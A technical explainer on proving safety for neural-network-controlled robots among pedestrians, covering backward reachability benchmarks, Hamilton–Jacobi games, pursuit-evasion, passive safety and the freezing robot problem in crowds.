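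- **CRISP** samples points in the outer set and tests whether each one reaches the goal. It then takes the largest box that fits inside the convex hull of the successful points, which is the smallest convex shape containing them.
- **CLEAN** takes the largest box that contains none of the failed points. It suits irregular sets, such as a ring, where the hull of the successful points would cover the hole. It is harder to compute because each failed point adds whole-number variables to the problem.

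CRISP and CLEAN use samples to propose a box, but the proof depends only on the forward check. If that check fails, the search starts again inside the rejected box, and after ten failures it returns nothing.

### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC divides the horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the start region and B backward steps from the target. To prove that the machine reaches the target, FaBRIC checks that the forward set at step F lies inside the inner set computed B steps back from the target.

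To verify avoidance, the forward sets up to step F must not overlap the unsafe set, and the forward set at step F must not overlap any outer set from zero to B steps back. These checks cover the whole horizon because a machine that collides k steps after step F must be in the k-step may-set at step F.

Akinwande and colleagues used at least three quarters of the steps for the forward part, because a backward step usually takes more computation. They set the split by hand for each problem.

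### Results on the three benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues tested DRiPy on a cart with a rotating weight, a unicycle model of a car, and the attitude of a rigid aircraft, using three sizes of network for each. For outer sets, they compared it over five backward steps with HyBReach-MILP, a mixed-integer method from the follow-up work by Rober, Katz and colleagues.

On the cart, HyBReach-MILP took just over a second and DRiPy took five to seven seconds, but DRiPy's set was 3.5 times smaller. On the unicycle, DRiPy's sets were more than 40 times smaller and took 2 to 32 minutes to compute, compared with 79 to 92 minutes for HyBReach-MILP.

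The largest gap was on the attitude problem, where DRiPy's sets were over 2,900 times smaller than those of the older method, HyBReach-MILP, and took less time to compute. HyBReach-MILP's set filled about 63 per cent of the operating domain, so it ruled out only the other 37 per cent. Part of the difference arose because HyBReach-MILP often hit the time limit of 15 minutes per solver call and had to return a looser box. An engineer with a fixed amount of time would face the same problem, but the ratios don't measure how tight HyBReach-MILP's sets could be if it were allowed to finish.

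Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC's inner sets with those from BURNS, the only earlier tool for nonlinear systems of this kind, which they reimplemented from its description. On the cart, BURNS found sets up to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's but took about four times as long. On the unicycle and attitude problems, BURNS found no usable set, but all three FaBRIC methods found one. CRISP usually found the largest set. On the attitude problem, it took about an hour and a half, while SHARP took around five hours to find a set about a fifth as large.

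The last comparison was between the full FaBRIC strategy and a leading forward-only method. These are the times in seconds for the largest network on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | States | Steps (F + B) | Forward only, both properties | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude | 6 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

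A single forward run checks both properties, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. FaBRIC's two runs together were 2.2 to 3.7 times faster than the forward run on the unicycle across the three network sizes, but took up to twice as long on the attitude problem. For ruling out collisions alone, FaBRIC was faster on both problems. The large saving on the unicycle came from replacing only three of the 50 forward steps, so the last forward steps were probably by far the slowest.

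These results show that FaBRIC is faster, but unlike the earlier obstacle example, they don't show that it can prove safety where the forward method fails. The benchmarks also hardly test the difference between may-sets and must-sets, because the attitude problem has no disturbance and the unicycle problem has a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in one variable.

The unicycle's description is also inconsistent. Its operating domain covers speeds from −1 to 1, but its start region has speeds of about 1.5. This may be a misprint, but an outer set covers only states inside the domain, so a backward proof would not apply to a start outside it.

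### When working backward helps

Backward analysis should help most when the unsafe set is small and the start region is large, or when runs from the start region split around an obstacle. Its first set is then small, and it has to bound the network only over states that could lead to the unsafe set. Once the backward sets are computed, a robot can also check its current state against them without a new analysis for each start region. The FaBRIC tests did not examine this case. The unicycle's start region is only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate, while its unsafe set is 0.4 wide.

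A controller that avoids obstacles well can make the analysis short. Rober, Katz and colleagues analysed a simplified quadrotor with six state variables and found that its first backward set lay entirely inside the unsafe set. No state outside the unsafe set could therefore enter it in one step, so none could ever enter it. The calculation took 28 seconds when they concentrated the splitting where the bounds were loosest, and over an hour when they cut every dimension into five. But their unsafe set included only states in which the quadrotor was inside the obstacle at a speed of up to 1 along each axis, so the proof does not cover faster collisions.

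A stabilising controller can instead make the backward sets grow, because it pulls states together as time runs forward. In the one-dimensional example, a target 0.5 wide has may-sets 1.4, 3.2 and 6.8 wide at one, two and three steps back. The exact sets grow this much, even without over-approximation. Restricting them to the operating domain can limit this growth, but only if the machine stays inside that domain.

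Modeling a crowd takes many more state variables than any of these tests used. A pedestrian's position and velocity on a flat floor take four numbers, so ten pedestrians take 40, and a robot with four state variables brings the total to 44. The number of linear programs per piece grows only in proportion to the number of variables, but the number of pieces grows exponentially. Cutting each dimension into five gives 15,625 pieces for the six-state quadrotor and about 6 × 10³⁰ for the robot and crowd.

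Some methods scale better. Shen and Chou's forward method handled 72 state variables without splitting. Albool and Shoukry's backward method handles much larger networks, but only if their activation functions are a particular kind of polynomial. In the two largest examples, its guarantees apply to simplified substitutes for the original systems, and Albool and Shoukry could only test empirically how well the substitutes matched the originals.

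An analyst also cannot treat the pedestrians one at a time if the robot's network takes all ten as inputs. The steering command that avoids one person may depend on where the other nine are, so each analysis would still have to allow for every position the others could be in.

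## Collisions that no controller can rule out, and the promise to stop in time

A may-set describes one controller, and a different controller might have avoided the collision. Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 1 metre per second towards the end wall of a corridor too narrow to turn in, and needs half a metre to stop. If the wall is two metres ahead and the network fails to brake, the state is in the network's may-set, and retraining could remove it from the set. If the wall is 30 centimetres ahead, the robot would hit it whichever network was in control.

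The unavoidable set contains only states like the one 30 centimetres from the wall, where no control can rule out a collision if everything else may behave in the worst way allowed. The set depends on the motion model, the limits on the robot's commands and the disturbance bound, but not on the network. Every controller's may-set contains the whole unavoidable set, so training can at best shrink the may-set to the unavoidable set.

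The unavoidable set is a thin strip for a wall but can be far larger for pedestrians, because a bound on their speed alone still allows them to chase the robot.

### A game between robot and pedestrian

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the unavoidable set by treating the robot and the pedestrian as opponents. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) traces it to the theory of differential games, in which players steer moving objects against each other. With time in discrete steps, the central equation is:

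V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

- x is the joint state of the robot and the pedestrian.
- g(x) is the margin to a collision, for example the distance between the two minus the distance at which they touch. It is negative during a collision.
- u is the robot's action, chosen from those its motors allow.
- w is the pedestrian's action, chosen from the disturbance bound W.
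- f gives the joint state one step later.
- V(x) is the safety value function. It is the smallest margin that will ever occur from x onwards if the robot tries to keep the margin large and the pedestrian tries to make it small.

V is negative exactly on the unavoidable set. Many papers also count states where V is zero as unsafe, which matters only on the boundary. The outer minimum ensures that a collision counts even if the two separate afterwards.

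To solve the equation, the analyst starts with V = g and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. After k rounds, V covers the next k steps. If another round leaves V unchanged, V covers unlimited time. In continuous time, the equation becomes a partial differential equation in which the robot maximises and the pedestrian minimises the rate at which V changes along the motion.

The robot sees the new state before it chooses its next action, so it can react. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this approach with planners that compute the other person's forward reachable set and keep the robot's whole plan outside it. Suppose a robot as fast as a pedestrian travels beside them, one metre away, both at 1.5 metres per second, and they collide if the distance falls to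 0.6 metres. The robot can veer off whenever the pedestrian does, so the state is not in the unavoidable set. But if the robot planned to carry on straight, after 0.36 seconds it would be close enough to collide with a pedestrian somewhere in the forward reachable set, so the forward method would reject the plan.

Leung and colleagues stored V in a table and used it in a full-scale car that had to swap lanes with a car beside it. The planner chose freely when the car was far from danger. Near the boundary of the unavoidable set, the controller allowed only actions that would keep V from falling, whatever the other car did. The robot car avoided collisions even when the other car made dangerous moves, and it drove more smoothly than it did with a controller that switched to a full evasive manoeuvre.

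### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

The computer must have a value of V for every joint state, so it stores V at the nodes of a grid and interpolates between them. The number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A five-dimensional example in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 nodes, or about 159 million. At four bytes per node, that takes 0.6 gigabytes. A sixth dimension with 100 nodes would raise this to 64 gigabytes, and a seventh to 6.4 terabytes.

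According to the overview, the practical limit on standard hardware is six dimensions. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, described problems of about five dimensions as intractable, so a decade of faster hardware seems to have added about one dimension. Seven dimensions are possible on a coarse grid with 20 nodes per dimension, or 1.28 billion nodes in total, but such a grid can miss a narrow gap between two people. Chen and Tomlin split a system into parts that do not influence each other, solved each part on a small grid and combined the results exactly, but this works only for systems that can be split this way.

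A robot's heading and speed take two state variables. Each pedestrian adds at least two more, for their position relative to the robot. The problem has four dimensions with one pedestrian, six with two and eight with three, which is already too many. Researchers also train neural networks to approximate V for larger groups, usually without a full proof.

Even where a grid is feasible, the result is exact only up to the grid's resolution, as Leung and colleagues note. Unlike the over-approximations in earlier sections, a grid solution is not guaranteed to err on the safe side.

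### Checking a learned controller with the same equation

If the robot's policy is fixed, the robot has nothing left to choose. The maximum over u disappears, and the equation becomes:

V_π(x) = min{ g(x), min over w of V_π(f(x, π(x), w)) }

The function V_π is negative on every state from which the controller π could collide at some step, which is the union of its may-sets over all steps. If V_π is negative and V is positive, the controller is at fault, because a better one could have avoided the collision. If both are negative, the fault lies earlier, because the robot should never have entered that state.

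Lin and colleagues used this approach for the taxiing aircraft and the rover with uncertain sensing. In the standard game, the robot knows the true state when it chooses its action. Without that knowledge, finding the best controller means solving a different and harder game, which they leave for future work. Checking a given controller is easier, because the sensing error can be treated as another disturbance that the opponent chooses.

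For a simple controller, they could calculate the worst error exactly. For the rover's network, they used the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN to bound its possible commands at each grid node under any allowed sensing error. They then let the opponent pick any command within those bounds. Everett criticized bounding the commands first, but here each node has its own bounds, so the calculation pairs each state only with commands that fit it. Computing the bounds took about 30 minutes for 100 million combinations of state and time, and solving for the value function took another 20 seconds.

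The network's unsafe sets were consistently larger than those of the controller it had learned to imitate, which chooses its actions by optimising over predicted motion. Part of the difference came from imperfect imitation and part from loose bounds, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much worse the network is.

The results also helped to improve the systems. The rover's position error grows by up to 10 centimetres per second in each direction while its headlights are off, and switching them on resets the error. Lin and colleagues used the value function to calculate how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state. For the aircraft, they searched over the controller's two settings and found values that kept it safe at the error level where the original controller failed.

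### One pursuer in an open plane

The game has a simple solution for one robot and one pedestrian on an open floor without walls. Suppose both can change direction instantly, and they touch when their centres are 0.6 metres apart. Suppose also that the pedestrian's top speed is 1.5 metres per second and the robot's is 1 metre per second.

If the distance between them is s, the margin is g = s − 0.6. The robot's best action is to run directly away, and the pedestrian's best reply is to follow, so the distance shrinks by half a metre each second. Any other direction lets the pedestrian close in faster. After one round with one-second steps, V = s − 1.1. After T seconds, as long as the two have not met, it is:

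V = s − 0.6 − 0.5T

A collision within T seconds is therefore unavoidable from any distance up to 0.6 + 0.5T metres. That distance is 5.6 metres for ten seconds and 30.6 metres for a minute. It keeps growing with T, so no starting distance is safe over unlimited time.

A robot that can move at 1.5 metres per second or faster can escape the pedestrian, because it can keep the distance between them from shrinking. Its unavoidable set is only the 0.6-metre disc in which they are already touching.

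Walls remove this advantage. Bopardikar and Suri (2011), in *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas*, recount a puzzle from the 1930s in which a lion chases an equally fast man in a closed arena. The mathematician Besicovitch showed that the man can avoid capture forever, although the lion can get arbitrarily close. Because a robot has physical size, a pursuer that could get arbitrarily close would collide with it. If the players take turns, which roughly corresponds to counting a small distance as capture, a single pursuer always succeeds in a closed convex room, within a number of moves that grows at most with the square of the room's diameter.

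### Safe from each pedestrian but not from all of them

Because the number of grid points grows quickly with each added pedestrian, researchers often solve the game separately for each robot-pedestrian pair. This misses collisions that pedestrians can force only by acting together.

If the robot can now also move at 1.5 metres per second, it can escape any single pedestrian it isn't already touching. Casini and Garulli (2024), in *A Family of Switching Pursuit Strategies for a Multi-Pursuer Single-Evader Game*, proved exactly when a group of pursuers can catch an equally fast evader on an open plane. Draw a disc of the contact radius around each pursuer and stretch a rubber band around all the discs. The pursuers can force a capture if the evader is inside the band. Otherwise, the evader can avoid capture forever by running straight away from the group.

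If three pedestrians stand at the corners of a triangle with 10-metre sides, checking them one at a time gives an unavoidable set of three discs with a total area of 3.4 square metres. The region inside the band has an area of about 62 square metres. Checking pedestrians one at a time underestimates the unavoidable set, so it errs on the unsafe side.

Two pedestrians are enough if the robot is between them. If each is five metres away, on opposite sides, the robot does best to run at right angles to the line joining them. Both pedestrians head for a point in front of it, and Casini and Garulli's formula gives the distance it covers before they catch it:

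(5² − 0.6²) / (2 × 0.6) = 20.5 metres

At 1.5 metres per second, this takes 13.7 seconds. The robot could have escaped if it had started more than 0.6 metres to one side of the line between them.

The pursuers don't even need to communicate. Patra, Surve and colleagues (2026), in *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies*, describe a rule that keeps an evader inside the ring as long as the pursuers are no slower. When the evader reaches the line between two neighbouring pursuers, both move outward at right angles to that line. They need to know everyone's position, but they don't need to know where the evader is heading. If they are strictly faster, they can also guarantee capture and an upper limit on the time it takes.

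A robot can be faster than everyone around it and still be unable to avoid a collision. *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader* (2020) gives conditions under which a ring of slower pursuers can catch the evader, including an example in which they move at 0.9 times its speed. The ring needs enough pursuers to keep the gaps too small for the evader to slip through.

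The same geometry can occur among agents that, like real pedestrians, aren't trying to cause a collision. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (Wang, Leung and Pavone, 2020) gives the example of a car boxed in by traffic. The car could avoid any one neighbour that swerved if the other lanes were clear, but the action that avoids one car leads into another, so there may be no action that is safe with respect to every neighbour.

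Wang and colleagues still calculate safety pair by pair, because a joint calculation would have too many dimensions. Their controller accounts for all the threatening cars at once, and they penalize the planner for approaching situations where a collision may be inevitable. The car should get boxed in less often as a result, but there is no proof that it never will.

### The promise to stop in time

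No controller can guarantee that a slow robot on an open floor will avoid a pedestrian determined to hit it. The usual solution is passive safety, which guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens.

Roboticists call a state an inevitable collision state if it leads to a collision whatever the robot does. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) describes a safety filter that forbids a robot from entering such states. When the analyst assumes the worst about other people's unknown movements, these states make up the unavoidable set. Passive safety requires only that the robot stay out of braking inevitable collision states, in which it can no longer be sure of stopping before it is hit.

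The gap the robot needs follows from how far each party can travel before the robot has stopped. Suppose the robot is driving straight at a pedestrian at speed v, takes τ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a:

1. During the reaction time, the robot travels vτ.
2. While braking, it travels v²/2a.
3. It stops after τ + v/a seconds, during which the pedestrian can walk 1.5(τ + v/a) metres towards it.
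4. Their centres must still be 0.6 metres apart at that moment.

The required gap is therefore:

d = 0.6 + vτ + v²/2a + 1.5(τ + v/a)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, this gives:

| Robot speed (m/s) | Robot's travel (m) | Pedestrian's travel (m) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
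| 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.55 | 4.6 |

The pedestrian's travel accounts for more than half the gap in most rows, and the robot can reduce it only by stopping sooner. Braking twice as hard from 1 metre per second would reduce the gap from 3.1 to 2.1 metres. The gap is also smaller in other directions. A pedestrian directly behind the robot could start 1.7 metres away and not reach it before it stopped, because the robot moves away while braking.

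*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) uses a formula of the same form for a delivery robot. It calculates the robot's braking distance as if the robot kept its full speed until it stopped, which doubles the braking term under steady braking. In the example, this would increase the gap at 1 metre per second from 3.1 to 3.6 metres.

Passive safety avoids the difficulty with groups because the robot responds to every pedestrian in the same way, by braking along its current path. If it can stop in time for each person separately, it can stop in time for all of them, so checking one person at a time is enough, and the check doesn't require a grid.

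The promise to stop in time also works over unlimited time, because a robot at rest satisfies it automatically. The robot can check before each move that it would still be able to stop safely afterwards. If the check fails, it carries out the braking manoeuvre it verified at the previous step. As long as it starts safely, it always has a verified way to stop.

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used a theorem prover to prove passive safety for a broad class of controllers. They left speeds, braking rates and reaction times as symbols, so the proof holds for any values, and they extended it to errors in sensing and in carrying out commands. They also proved that a robot obeying the safety rules can still reach waypoints and get through an intersection under stated conditions, which matters because a robot that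 never moves is passively safe too.

### Contact below an injury threshold

Stopping before every possible contact is impractical for a robot arm that works next to people. Its controller can instead guarantee that any contact will be too weak to injure them. The 2024 version of ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for industrial robots, sets limits on force, pressure and energy. It also includes a reduced-speed mode, which treats any contact as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 metres per second.

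In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) argue that this speed limit alone is not enough. Measurements they cite show that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at that speed, and the limit assumes that the robot has no sharp parts. The risk of injury also depends on whether the robot clamps the person against something. In one study they cite, serious skin injuries required impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move than when it was clamped.

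Their system computes the space that each part of the robot and of the person's body could occupy during the next move and the braking that would follow. If the two regions overlap, contact is possible, and the system checks whether the robot could clamp the person against a wall, a table or another part of itself. It can rule out clamping if, for instance, the gap is wider than the body part or the robot is moving away from the surface. Finally, it checks that the robot's kinetic energy is below the limit for that body part and type of contact, and brakes if it isn't.

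This lets the arm move faster than if the system treated every contact as clamping. But like most methods of this kind, it assumes the person does not actively move into a harmful contact, so the impact speed never exceeds the robot's own. Among pedestrians, this assumption is doubtful. If someone walks at 1.5 metres per second into a robot coming the other way at 0.25, the closing speed is seven times the robot's speed. Impact energy grows with the square of the closing speed, so it is 49 times the energy calculated from the robot's speed alone.

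### What stopping leaves out

A passively safe robot may still get hit. Someone looking at a phone can walk into it at full speed or trip over it, and the promise still holds if the robot was standing still. The robot may also have caused the accident. Mitsch and colleagues point out that passive safety allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", leaving others no way to avoid it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops abruptly on a motorway and causes a rear-end collision. In a corridor, a person who swerves around the stopped robot might bump into someone else.

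Mitsch and colleagues therefore also define passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to stop early enough to leave people room to stop too. This depends on assumptions about how quickly people react and how hard they can brake. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second takes half a second to react and then slows down at 2 metres per second squared. They need 1.3 metres to stop, which raises the required gap from 3.1 to 4.4 metres for a robot moving at 1 metre per second.

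Even this stronger promise covers only collisions, so a robot that stops in a doorway and blocks everyone still keeps it. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics*, measure this kind of disturbance separately. They estimate how far each pedestrian has to move out of the robot's way and how much the robot changes the flow of the crowd. Their model includes indirect effects, because one person who steps aside may force the next to do the same.

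## Why the bounds become too loose in a crowd

A passively safe robot moves only while it can be sure of stopping before anyone reaches it. This rule rarely stops it in an empty hall, but in a crowd the robot may fail to meet the condition almost all the time. It then stops or dithers because its planner judges every way forward unsafe, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe the same failure as an optimisation problem that may have no feasible solution when the planner must stay strictly outside a cautious region around every pedestrian.

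### Four sources of conservatism

Freezing is sometimes the right answer. If people fill a corridor from wall to wall and won't move, there is no safe way through. But often a person could walk through the same crowd without trouble, so the robot's bound must be ruling out paths that are in fact safe. There are four ways this can happen:

- The computed set is larger than the true one, because of the enclosures a reachability tool uses.
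- The disturbance bound is too wide. It allows pedestrians to do things they almost never do, such as turning round instantly and charging at the robot.
- The analysis ignores what the robot will observe later. It keeps the robot away from everywhere a pedestrian could be in two seconds, although in one second the robot will have seen which way they went.
- The analysis ignores that people make way. It predicts pedestrians as if the robot weren't there.

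Tighter analysis of the robot's network reduces only the excess from enclosures. It can't shrink the unavoidable set, which doesn't depend on the network.

Forward analysis ignores later observations because of how it is formulated, not because of numerical error. Leung and colleagues call this an "open-loop mentality". Developers usually limit the effect by computing the reachable set over a short horizon and recomputing it often.

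### How fast the discs fill the floor

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much room a worst-case bound leaves. As in the stopping example, pedestrians can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction, and a pedestrian touches the robot when their centres are 0.6 metres apart. The robot is certain to avoid a pedestrian t seconds from now only if its centre is then outside a disc of radius 0.6 + 1.5t metres around the pedestrian's current position.

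Suppose people are scattered at random, with an average of 0.2 per square metre. A corridor 3 metres wide and 10 metres long would then hold six people on average, which few would call crowded. A given point is outside every disc if nobody is currently within a distance r of it. On average, 0.2πr² people are that close, and because they are scattered at random, the probability that nobody is that close is exp(−0.2πr²).

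| Time ahead (seconds) | Radius of each disc (metres) | Probability that a point is outside every disc |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 32% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.03% |

A plan that had to stay clear of these discs for two seconds would almost never have a free place to end. Real crowds aren't scattered at random, and people who walk in groups leave larger gaps between groups, but the discs grow so quickly that they soon cover those gaps too.

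Passive safety demands less because the robot only has to look ahead to its next stop. Even so, the required gap to someone straight ahead was 1.5 metres at a speed of 0.3 metres per second and 3.1 metres at 1 metre per second, while the mean distance to the nearest pedestrian at this density is about 1.1 metres.

The nearest person usually isn't straight ahead, so this comparison is a little too harsh. The exact condition is that nobody is within 0.6 + 1.5T metres of the robot's stopping point, where T is its stopping time in seconds. With the reaction time and braking rate used before, T is 0.5 seconds at 0.3 metres per second and 1.2 seconds at 1 metre per second. The robot could therefore drive at 0.3 metres per second from about 32 per cent of random spots, and at 1 metre per second from about 3 per cent.

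All of this conservatism comes from the assumptions about pedestrian motion, not from numerical approximation. The discs are the exact reachable sets of a pedestrian who can turn instantly, and the calculation involves no neural network. If a loose enclosure of the robot's own motion added 10 centimetres to each radius, the probability at one second would fall from 6.3 to 4.8 per cent, so removing that excess would hardly help. Halving the assumed walking speed would raise the probability from 6.3 to 32 per cent.

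### Reachable sets against a fixed safety zone

Whether a bound is too loose depends on what other bounds the robot could use. *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments* (Liu, Roehm and colleagues, 2017) compared reachable sets with the simpler rules behind industrial safety standards and found that reachable sets gave the robot more room.

A method developed at Bosch and the Technical University of Munich assumes that pedestrians walk at up to 2 metres per second and accelerate at up to 0.6 metres per second squared. The robot measures each person's position and velocity, then computes every place that person could reach under both limits before the robot has stopped. It uses these places to check whether it can still stop in time.

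The limit on acceleration tightens the bound the most. After one second, it keeps a pedestrian within 0.3 metres of where they would be if they kept the same speed and direction, not counting measurement error. The limit on speed alone would allow them to be anywhere within 2 metres of where they started.

Liu and colleagues simulated a robot that had to travel about 23 metres among 25 or 60 pedestrians. They compared their method with two others. One used a fixed zone around the robot, sized for a person approaching at full speed, with an outer part where the robot only slows down. The other was the usual passive-safety check, which assumes people may move at full speed in any direction. The table gives the robot's average speed in metres per second over ten runs.

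| Pedestrians | Robot's direction | Full speed in any direction | Fixed zone | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | With the flow | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 25 | Across it | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 25 | Against it | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 60 | With the flow | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| 60 | Across it | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 60 | Against it | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The robot always reached its goal and never hit anyone while moving. The advantage was greatest when the robot travelled with a dense flow, because the reachable set of someone walking away lies mostly ahead of them and leaves the space behind them free. Against the flow, the sets lie across the robot's path, so even with the best method it moved at a tenth of its top speed, even though the simulated pedestrians actively avoided it.

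Part of the gain comes from a stronger assumption about people. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second would need more than two seconds to stop under the assumed limit, but people can stop much faster. Liu and colleagues tested the limits on recordings of 420 pedestrians in a Zurich street, and 98.8 per cent of about 20,000 cases stayed inside the computed sets. In 229 of the 241 failures, the person moved faster than 2 metres per second, so a rule that relies on the same top speed would also have failed. Only 12 failures were due to people changing direction too quickly.

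That is encouraging, but the test is weaker than it looks because Liu and colleagues chose the acceleration limit using the same recordings, and the people in them weren't avoiding a robot.

### Why perfect prediction does not prevent freezing

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) claimed that individual predictions and their uncertainty "have little to do with the frozen robot problem". They disagreed with the many researchers who thought the solution was to predict each pedestrian more accurately. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), sets out the argument in detail.

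Let r be the robot's path and q₁, …, qₙ the paths of n pedestrians. A cost c(r, q₁, …, qₙ) adds up the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions. The planner chooses the r with the lowest expected cost:

J(r) = E[c(r, q₁, …, qₙ)]

The argument then goes as follows:

1. The planner predicts the pedestrians' paths independently of the robot's path. Whatever r it considers, the predicted q₁, …, qₙ stay the same.
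2. Suppose the predictions are perfect. The expectation disappears, and the planner has to fit r into the space that the known paths leave free.
3. The area is fixed, so each added pedestrian leaves less free space. As n grows, the cost of even the best path rises without limit.
4. Uncertain predictions spread each pedestrian over a larger part of the floor, so they can only make the cost higher.
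5. Better predictions of individuals therefore prevent freezing only below some density.
6. People do get through dense crowds, and they do it by adjusting their paths to make room for each other.
7. The planner should therefore predict the pedestrians' paths and the robot's path together.

The second step depends on what "perfect prediction" means. Suppose four friends are walking side by side down a corridor and would part to let a robot through. A planner that knew exactly where they would walk if the robot weren't there would find no gap, but one that also predicted their reaction to the robot would find one. The argument shows that a planner that treats people's paths as fixed can't find a gap that would open only as the robot approaches, however accurately it predicts those paths.

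The fourth step always holds for reachable sets, but not for predictions in general. A prediction can show a gap where none will appear, so uncertainty raises the best cost on average but not in every case. A sound reachable set contains the path the pedestrian will actually take, so a robot that avoids the whole set never has more room than one that knows the path.

Perfect prediction would remove three of the four sources of conservatism. The bound would contain no numerical excess and no unrealistic behaviour, and later observations would have no uncertainty left to resolve. The robot would still freeze in a dense enough crowd, because the planner would still ignore the fact that people make way for it.

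But the claim that uncertainty has little to do with freezing is too strong for thinner crowds. In the example with 0.2 people per square metre, a robot that knew everyone's path would find 80 per cent of the floor free at any moment, compared with 6 per cent under the worst-case bound for one second ahead. Free floor doesn't guarantee a connected path, but at this density most of the lost room comes from the bound on pedestrians. Failing to allow for people making way probably becomes the main problem only as the crowd thickens.

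### The cafeteria experiment

To predict everyone's path together, Trautman and Krause treated the robot as one more member of the crowd. Their method starts with a separate probability distribution over each person's path, and over the robot's. It multiplies these together and then scales down every combination in which two paths come close at the same time:

P(r, q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ ψ(r, q₁, …, qₙ) · P(r) · P(q₁) ⋯ P(qₙ)

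The factor ψ is a product with one term, 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²), for each pair of paths at each time step. The distance between the two paths at that step is d, h sets how much space they keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the method penalises closeness. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, observes the crowd and repeats. Because the most probable combination usually involves everyone giving way a little, the robot heads for gaps that haven't opened yet.

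Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). The robot had to travel 6 metres through a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner received tracking data on the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The team collected 488 runs over about three months.

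They compared five ways of steering:

- a cooperative planner of the kind just described
- a version that also predicts which food counter each person is heading for
- a noncooperative planner with the same predictions of individuals, including their likely destinations, but no interaction between them and the robot
- a reactive planner that drives straight ahead and chooses the fastest speed it considers safe, up to 0.3 metres per second
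- human operators with a remote control

An operator stopped the robot, and the run counted as unsafe, if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63 per cent of its 126 runs, the basic cooperative planner in 28 per cent of 89, and the version with destinations in 19 per cent of 108.

The noncooperative robot found no safe way through the middle of the crowd, but it seldom just stood still. It tried to creep along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. Trautman and colleagues regard this as a form of freezing, and it fits the broader definition, which includes unnecessary evasive moves. But a more precise robot would presumably avoid some of these failures.

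The overall rates also exaggerate the benefit of cooperation, because the noncooperative planner faced dense crowds more often. Trautman and colleagues sorted the runs into bands by average density. The four densest bands contained 46 per cent of the noncooperative runs, but only 19 per cent of the runs with the best cooperative planner. If that cooperative planner had the same unsafe rate in each band but faced the noncooperative planner's mix of densities, it would be unsafe in about 32 per cent of runs, which reduces the threefold difference to about twofold. That is still a substantial improvement, though some bands contain only a few runs.

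Trautman, who invented the cooperative planner, was the operator in every run and used his own judgement to decide when the robot needed an emergency stop. He also walked within a few metres of the robot, which may have affected how the crowd behaved.

The reactive planner is the closest of the five to a passively safe robot. It predicts people's movements half a second ahead, which is how long the robot needs to stop from full speed. It was never unsafe, but it slowed sharply as the crowd thickened and stopped moving forward when the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. It then waited for the crowd to thin, so none of its runs has a higher average density.

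The human operators never needed an emergency stop in 85 runs and outperformed every planner at all densities. This is good evidence that a way through usually existed and that the robot could follow it. Even the operators found densities above 0.8 people per square metre extremely difficult.

Trautman and colleagues say that their best planner performed about as well as the operators at densities near 1 person per square metre. This can only refer to travel time, because all five of that planner's runs in the two densest bands were unsafe.

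### Does frequent replanning solve the problem?

A robot can replace its two-second plan every tenth of a second, using new observations each time, but Trautman argues that this isn't enough. He reasons that at each step the planner still has less information than it would with perfect prediction, and even a planner with perfect prediction fails in a dense crowd. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) agree that replanning isn't enough in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, where they list it among earlier attempts to control uncertainty.

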